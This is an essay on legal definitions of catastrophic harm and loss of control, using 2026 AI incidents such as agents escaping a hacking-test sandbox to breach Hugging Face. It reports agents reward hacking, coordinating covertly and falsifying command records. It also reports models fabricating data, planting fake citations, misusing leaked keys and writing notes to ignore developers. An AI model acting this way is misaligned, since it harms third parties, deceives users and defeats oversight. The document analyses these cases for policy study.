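# Legal definitions of catastrophic harm and loss of control, and how they classify AI incidents

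## Background: AI incidents and the laws that classify them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had directed them to do it. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws defining which AI accidents companies must report to a government. In an early test of California's definition, the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

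### The breach of Hugging Face

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which developers usually run before release. The evaluation involved here, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each of its 898 tasks gives the model a piece of software with a flaw, which the model has to use to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test on agents, meaning copies of a model that work through a long task on their own with tools such as a command line. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest came from its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) explained that, to find the upper limit of the agents' skill, it left out the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks. Containment depended on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep a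 model under test away from outside systems. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, only a link to an internal service from which agents could install software.

Agents found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, though the test permitted neither. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the shared message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands, always on a small scale.

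The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Some ExploitGym tasks unintentionally have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But a published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on how a model obtained its flag, and the agents put much of their later effort into fooling it. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack gained them nothing. In July, OpenAI described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from about 1,300 transcripts that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer.

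The main compromise of Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it did not yet know whose models had attacked it. Its staff had reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19. OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

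OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The timing matters legally because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, not from the incident itself.

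Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. When it reported this, it was still checking whether the attack had reached customer or partner data. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. No deaths or injuries have been reported. OpenAI nonetheless called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and, in August, a "warning shot".

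On August 10 the California Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told members that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is a fair description of the text. It is still puzzling that the state's channel for serious AI incidents did not cover an event that OpenAI thought grave enough to quarantine a model and delay its main training runs.

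### The basic terms

People in the industry use "frontier model" loosely for the most capable models of the moment. California law instead sets a measurable threshold, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to. Neither definition requires public release, so an unreleased model can be a frontier model, and its developer must file the same incident reports. Only frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk.

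Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits its developer set. The test in the Hugging Face case called for hacking, so the hacking itself was not misaligned, but the agents' choice of what to hack was. OpenAI identified four patterns behind this misalignment: cheating for a higher score (reward hacking), persisting at tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from other agents. During the attack, one agent wrote "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

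Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe and lasting the loss must be. Several days of hacking that nobody at OpenAI knew about would meet a loose definition but probably not a strict one, since the company could still shut the runs down once it noticed.

### What incident reporting is for

In the opening of SB 53, the Legislature says that timely incident reports keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let the government respond if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. It considered voluntary reporting insufficient because not every developer was reporting consistently. The report is short and covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It goes to the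 Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law, so filing a report does not make it public.

These reasons cover two purposes, learning of harm that has already happened and getting early warning of harm that might. The most useful reports for early warning concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A definition that requires injury serves the first purpose but largely fails to serve the second. California partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But these assessments are the developers' own estimates of what might go wrong, so they are a poor substitute for reports of actual events.

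Without a duty to report, what outsiders learn depends heavily on the company. Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI let in. OpenAI limited those investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from their scope, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues wrote, however, that the company was very forthcoming and that, except where they noted otherwise, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

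The case was not isolated. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and into three outside organizations. Mission Local also mentions a disclosure by Meta and a May incident, uncovered by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how often this has happened at companies that did not disclose it. No official could answer.

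### The laws in order

The European Union's AI Act, the first of these laws, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had to report serious incidents. The Act defines these incidents by four kinds of harm and sets no minimum number of victims.

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. An analysis by the California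 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 dropped the shutdown and audit requirements and extended the reporting deadline to 15 days. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but this can't be tested because the bill never became law.

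New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version it passed prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which California's law does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on terms that brought it closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents set up the message board they used in the attack. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, SB 315 is the first state AI law to require independent audits. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized"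 and as a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states. As of December 2026, however, only California's law is in effect.

Congress has passed no comparable law. The main federal proposal on incident reporting is Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a test environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

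California may revise its own law sooner. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for amendments to SB 53 that would cover models under training or evaluation. On November 18, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### How a statutory definition is built

A trigger is a condition that makes an incident reportable. SB 53 has four triggers (T1 to T4), and any one is enough. A trigger is met only if all its elements (E1, E2 and so on) are true and no exclusion applies. An exclusion removes from the definition something that would otherwise fall within it.

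The third trigger in SB 53 is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." The matching line in the federal FRONTIER Act bill says only "Loss of control of such model," so it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Under the bill, a model's escape from a sandbox might be reportable by itself, depending on what counts as loss of control, which neither text defines.

Other triggers depend on further definitions. The second covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause very large harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control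 of its developer or user. Readers can easily miss that both conditions are required. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an otherwise careful guide to the law, lists the large harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, any unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model would count, however small the damage.

SB 53's exclusions are also easy to misread. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A separate exclusion limits the fourth trigger, on deception, to behavior outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the deception trigger and only to tests designed to provoke deception, although KQED and Mission Local both took it to cover incidents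 during safety evaluations in general. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. If OpenAI had lost control of an agent in that evaluation and the agent had caused a death, OpenAI would still have had to report it under the third trigger.

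## How companies and officials use the terms in safety reporting

OpenAI uses two definitions of catastrophic harm. The Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm in its April 2025 version as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI publishes to comply with California and European Union law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under the Frontier Governance Framework but would not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

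OpenAI acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" from those in the laws, because the company wants the policy to advance the science of managing severe risks and to keep up with its own practice. The voluntary policy is also broader than the laws in one respect, since it applies whether or not a model passes their thresholds for computing power.

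Even OpenAI's compliance document doesn't copy California's definition of catastrophic risk exactly. The statute counts serious injuries together with deaths, while OpenAI's sentence mentions only deaths. This probably matters little, because OpenAI adds that its term "systemic risk" includes catastrophic risk as California defines it. OpenAI's definition of loss of control differs more from the statute. It covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as well as any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. California lists such crimes separately from evading control, so OpenAI's category is wider than the statutory phrase.

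OpenAI grades loss of control in three tiers of capability. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks at less than expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. The tiers describe what a model can do rather than events, so a model could escape a badly built sandbox and still be Tier 1, or be Tier 3 without ever having escaped from anything.

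OpenAI gave the same kind of answer before California's law existed. A reporting scheme that grew out of a G7 agreement on AI asked developers how they define risks, including "unreasonable" ones. OpenAI replied in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with its scorecard of capability levels, in which a "High" score obliges the company to add safeguards. The scorecard is a reasonable way to decide when to take precautions, but it is not much help in deciding whether a past incident was catastrophic.

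The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, numbers like those in the Preparedness Framework. When California's law was about to take effect, Anthropic left the policy in place and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, has called that document a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Calvin's point also applies in part to OpenAI. Its compliance document covers released models, but it covers internal ones, such as the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting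 around oversight.

Google DeepMind and Meta define serious harms more by description than by numbers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, sets capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", but gives no figure for deaths or damage. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 lists catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and has no category for loss of control. One listed outcome is the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Such a break-in would be catastrophic under Meta's framework even if it cost only a few million dollars, which is far below California's threshold.

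SB 53 has therefore changed how large developers use the term in documents they write for the state more than how they use it elsewhere. A company may keep a different threshold in its voluntary policy, as OpenAI does.

### What officials and companies called the same events

The breach of Hugging Face has at least five official descriptions. OpenAI wrote that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". California's emergency office treated the breach as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI model. In a letter of August 4 on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agent had "escaped the testing environment" and blamed the company for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. Later that month Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena over what his office called a "massive" data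 breach in the headline of *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). In state law, a data breach usually means unauthorized access to personal information. Hugging Face had not confirmed any such access when it first reported the attack.

The fifth description came from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in autumn 2026. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents" more than 80 times in tests. OpenAI has not publicly disclosed so many cases, and outside researchers have not found so many. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In the statement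 NPR quotes, he does not dispute or explain the number.

It is hard to know what the 80 are. The quoted words are the state's, and OpenAI may have described the same events differently to Bonta's office. The unit is also unclear. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack alone would exceed 80 if the state were counting agents, but it would add only one to a total of incidents. The state may also be counting test runs, separate escapes, or occasions on which an agent reached the internet without permission. Some of these would be alarming and others fairly routine. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, which may be why the public figure comes with so little detail.

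The figure also doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its reporting duties. Even if OpenAI lost control 80 times, SB 53's loss-of-control trigger would have required no reports if nobody was hurt. Bonta sued under other laws, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, and neither claim depends on a statutory definition of loss of control. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. California wants the court to make the company change its practices and pay money.

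Bonta has been cautious about describing the attack as a loss of control. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the attorney general dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth first. His office called it "entirely foreseeable". A lawyer who wants to hold a company liable has good reason to say this, since it is harder to blame anyone for an accident nobody could have predicted. OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", which emphasizes the agents' role. Both descriptions can be true, since the agents chose the target while OpenAI was testing them without its usual safeguards, by its own choice, in an environment that turned out to have security flaws.

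Anthropic's account of its own incidents also moved between operational error and misalignment. In the break-ins that the company disclosed in July, an evaluation partner had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from that position, according to thezvi's post. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

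The revised account is more convincing, because a misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet but not what it did there. Anthropic also had a case that could not be attributed to an escape or a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

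### The German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history. They published their report on September 4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the takeover.

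OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behavior that OpenAI had already reported.

The first reason may well be correct as a matter of definition, because a wiki invites visitors to edit it and agents can fill one with posts without breaking into anything. But OpenAI had a procedure for telling people about security incidents and none for lesser misbehavior on other people's websites, so how it labeled the incident determined whether it had to disclose it. European rules had a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that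 the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category.

The second reason is weaker. If a company can stay silent about an episode because it resembles an earlier one, then the tenth episode is less worth reporting than the first, yet someone judging the company's containment would want to know about the repetition. The decision also hurt OpenAI. Outsiders disclosed the wiki episode, and later an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, before the company acknowledged either. OpenAI then conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for such disclosures and promised to publish criteria for unauthorized activity that falls short of a breach.

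### OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework

OpenAI published the criteria on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It defines misalignment broadly enough to include incidents in which nobody is hurt and nothing is stolen, so the wiki episode would qualify, at least for review.

The process starts with an employee. Anyone at OpenAI may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then look into it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, they ask what occurred, what remains unknown, whether the behavior affected anyone outside the company, and whether public disclosure is appropriate. They then assign the case to one of three tracks:

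1. Ready for disclosure, for cases that need little further investigation. OpenAI aims to publish these within six business days.
2. Minor investigation, for cases that need more technical review first. The target is 12 business days.
3. Larger investigation, for complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review. OpenAI has set no fixed timetable for these.

OpenAI staff can ask for an incident to be disclosed, but the technical teams decide. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though it may have to withhold details because of security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations. A published report should cover what happened, any harm caused and how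 the company discovered the incident.

OpenAI uses its judgment to decide what to disclose and does not promise to publish every odd output. It favors publication when an example might help other developers anticipate problems they are likely to meet, reveal a weakness in safeguards or challenge assumptions about how models behave, and it says it leans toward transparency when a case's significance is uncertain. The company admits that these criteria are loose and wants to develop more objective ones with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists.

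The third track is the weak point because it has no deadline and will generally take cases that involve third parties. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone there. The wiki also belonged to a third party, so that incident probably would have too. The deadlines therefore apply mostly to misbehavior inside the company or of little consequence outside it, and not to the incidents that outsiders have most reason to hear about. There is a case for this, since a company should warn the victim of a break-in and let it repair the damage before publishing the details. OpenAI could still publish an initial notice quickly, but the framework leaves that to its discretion.

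OpenAI published six reports along with the framework. Two of them describe problems with summaries, the notes a model writes to itself to continue a long task. An unreleased model wrote summaries that included instructions to ignore what developers had told it, including the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.

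Two more reports began with ordinary questions. In one, a user asked a model for earnings figures in a California county. The model searched public code for exposed access keys and used one without authorization. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. In the other, a user asked for a list of large lakes. The model worked out the right answer with a short program, but when the user asked for a citation, it uploaded its own file to the internet to have something to cite, and didn't tell the user.

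The remaining two resemble the Hugging Face case on a small scale. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to trade requests and answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate. In the other, agents working together uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting site so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

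None of the six appears to have injured anyone, and the harm in most of them is slight. OpenAI was also slow to publish them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of the earnings and lakes cases to May 25, 114 days before OpenAI published them, and the discovery of the most recent case to August 9, 38 days before publication. These delays predate the new deadlines, so they reflect the old practice and don't show whether the new one works. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual instances, do not show how often misalignment occurs, and do not reflect the full range of severity that the framework covers.

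### Disagreements about meaning and disagreements about facts

These disputes can be sorted by whether the two sides would still disagree if they used the same definition. In the Hugging Face case, the emergency office and the attorney general mostly would not. Both accept that agents left their test environment and broke into another company, but they were applying different laws. OpenAI could have lost control of its agents and still have had nothing to report. What OpenAI knew about its test environment before July is a question of fact that no definition of loss of control can settle.

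Anthropic's count of its own incidents rose from three to four only because it found another incident. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also turned out to have had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the missing set contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and Anthropic found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". The count of four therefore depends on where Anthropic set the threshold for severity. California's 80 may include events that would fall below that threshold, so the two numbers don't show which company had the worse year.

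The word "low" raises the same problem in forecasts of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models as of July 15. The section on misalignment argues through a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting most of a model's behavior is very unlikely. The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the evidence might still have supported the old rating, so the change was partly a choice of wording.

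Anthropic changed another rating without changing what the rating scale meant. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, the company retroactively revised its assessment of the risk of its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons because it discovered that one of the filters guarding against such help had had a gap for eleven months.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher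 risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR and Anthropic thus agree on the rating but disagree about much of the basis for it. This matters for the next report because capabilities are growing. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the rating will no longer hold as they improve, whereas good safeguards might keep the risk low for longer. The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic used neither that right nor its right to redact, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

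A second review, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research, drew on much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July 15. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between strong models. Some of it may be about wording, because Anthropic had revised the definition of its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

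## What a fixed legal test can and cannot do for a disputed term

Some of these disputes would disappear if everyone used the same definition, and a legislature can supply one. How much that settles depends on why people disagree. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) illustrates this with two disagreements about a painting. People who disagree about whether it is in oil or tempera agree on what those words mean, so they can settle the question by examining the paint. That won't help if they disagree about whether the painting is a work of art, because their dispute is about what counts as art.

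### Contested concepts

Gallie thought that arguments over words like "art" and "democracy" can go on forever even when everyone argues honestly and well. To show how, Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, where one team relies on speed and another on direction. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are whoever plays best. Supporters therefore argue about which team is winning and what counts as winning.

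A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, if it meets seven conditions:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement is open, meaning that it may change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria.
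6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, as many democratic movements do with the French Revolution.
7. The competition between them plausibly helps to keep up or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie added the last two to rule out plain confusion, where people use one word for two different things and would stop arguing if they noticed.

"Catastrophic" fits these conditions badly, because a catastrophe is not an achievement and much of the disagreement in company documents is about numbers. OpenAI's two thresholds, thousands of deaths in one framework and more than 50 in the other, define two concepts with similar names, and distinguishing them is enough to clear up the disagreement.

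"Control" fits the label "essentially contested" better. Keeping control of an AI system is an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. Someone who cares most about being able to stop the system may think OpenAI kept control in July, while someone who cares most about directing it will think OpenAI lost control for days. The fit is still partial, because even "control" lacks an exemplar that all sides accept. The label should also be used warily because, as Karklina (2022) notes in writing about human dignity in international law, calling a vague concept essentially contested is tempting when it relieves people of the pressure to define it.

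Gallie noted that a philosopher can propose a meaning for a disputed term, and the disputants can end their disagreement by adopting it. A legislature can impose a meaning without their consent, adding the points system and the judge that Gallie's imaginary championship lacks. But Gallie doubted that points could ever show which team had really played best. Similarly, a statute can settle who has to file a report without showing that anyone was wrong about what control is.

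Ending the argument over the term might even be a loss. Gallie held that rival uses of a concept have "permanent potential critical value" for one's own. California's loss-of-control trigger requires death or injury, and people who think an AI system can be out of control without hurting anybody are making a useful criticism of it. They could hardly make that criticism if the statutory definition were the only one in use.

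### Open texture

A word can also fail to settle a case when nobody disputes its meaning, because its users never considered such a case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in a 1945 paper. *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020) quotes his claim that most of our empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions". Waismann's example was a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. People who use the word "cat" have never decided whether such a creature would be one. They weren't careless, since the word may be perfectly clear for every animal they have met.

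The paper *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters in practice for AI incidents. Investigators who don't know whether OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents on July 12 need more logs. But if they know that staff could have stopped the agents at any time but had no idea what the agents were doing, more logs won't settle whether staff had control, because that depends on what "control" means.

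Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gave the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and thought that every legal rule has both. New doubtful cases keep arriving because "human invention and natural processes continually throw up such variants on the familiar". Logic alone can't settle them, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and in Hart's view a good decision will depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

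Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* likens this picture to prototype theory, a theory in psychology and linguistics that people sort things by how closely they resemble a typical example. For many people, the typical loss of control is probably an AI system that resists being switched off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a target nobody had given them, as such a system might, but they continued for days because nobody had noticed, and they never fought off a shutdown. Since the case only partly resembles the typical example, it is unsurprising that people classify it differently.

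Hart was thinking mainly of judges, but under SB 53 the first person to classify an event works for the developer, which has to decide whether to report it. This seems to me the most serious practical consequence of open texture for incident reporting. An employee acting in good faith may still resolve a doubtful case in the way that causes the company less trouble, and if the company doesn't report it, officials may never learn that there was a doubt. The employee also can't leave the question open, as a philosopher can with the giant cat, because the developer has only 15 days to report. Schauer's *Friedrich Waismann and the Distinctive Logic of Legal Language* is about this feature of law, that questions often have no ready legal answer but must be decided anyway.

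### Rules that cover too much or too little

Hart thought that the rule clearly applied to its core cases. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller disagreed, and Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) recounts the case he used in reply. Some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule should keep it out, or even that it counted as a vehicle for the purposes of the rule. He argued that one can never know whether a rule applies without asking what it is for.

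Schauer's earlier book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) argues that any rule picks out a class of cases that usually, but not always, matter for its purpose. If a restaurant bans dogs to keep its customers undisturbed, the rule is overinclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and underinclusive because it admits a screaming child. Careful drafting reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

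The breach of Hugging Face is a case of underinclusion. SB 53's third trigger plainly did not apply because nobody was hurt, although the event arguably fell within the law's purpose, which included early notice of emerging risks. In that respect it is the reverse of Fuller's truck example. People disagree about whether OpenAI lost control, but this is not a penumbral case, because the trigger would not apply under any meaning of "control".

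I don't think the emergency office should have followed the law's purpose and asked for a report anyway. A company has to be able to tell from the text what the law requires of it, and the Legislature could have left out the injury requirement, as the federal FRONTIER Act bill does. If including it was a mistake, legislators should be the ones to correct it.

Fixed tests can also settle ordinary cases quickly. Hart criticized the legal realists, a school of American lawyers who stressed how uncertain legal rules are, for treating hard cases in the appeal courts as typical. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had conceded that they are not. Schauer quotes his remark that litigated cases resemble ordinary disputes about as much as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" resembles normal life. News coverage of AI also favors unusual cases. Most misbehavior by models is more like the six cases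 OpenAI published in September, none of which appears to have injured anyone. Anybody can check those against an injury requirement in a few minutes, though the answer may not be useful.

### What rules and standards cost

A rule fixes its test in advance, for example by naming a number of victims, while a standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable" risk, leaves the test to judgment afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how often people will use the law.

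Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a rule costs $100 to write and $1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $10 to write and $5 each time. After 22 cases, the standard is still slightly cheaper, at $120 in total against $122 for the rule. After 23, the rule is cheaper, at $123 against $125, and its advantage grows by $4 with each further case.

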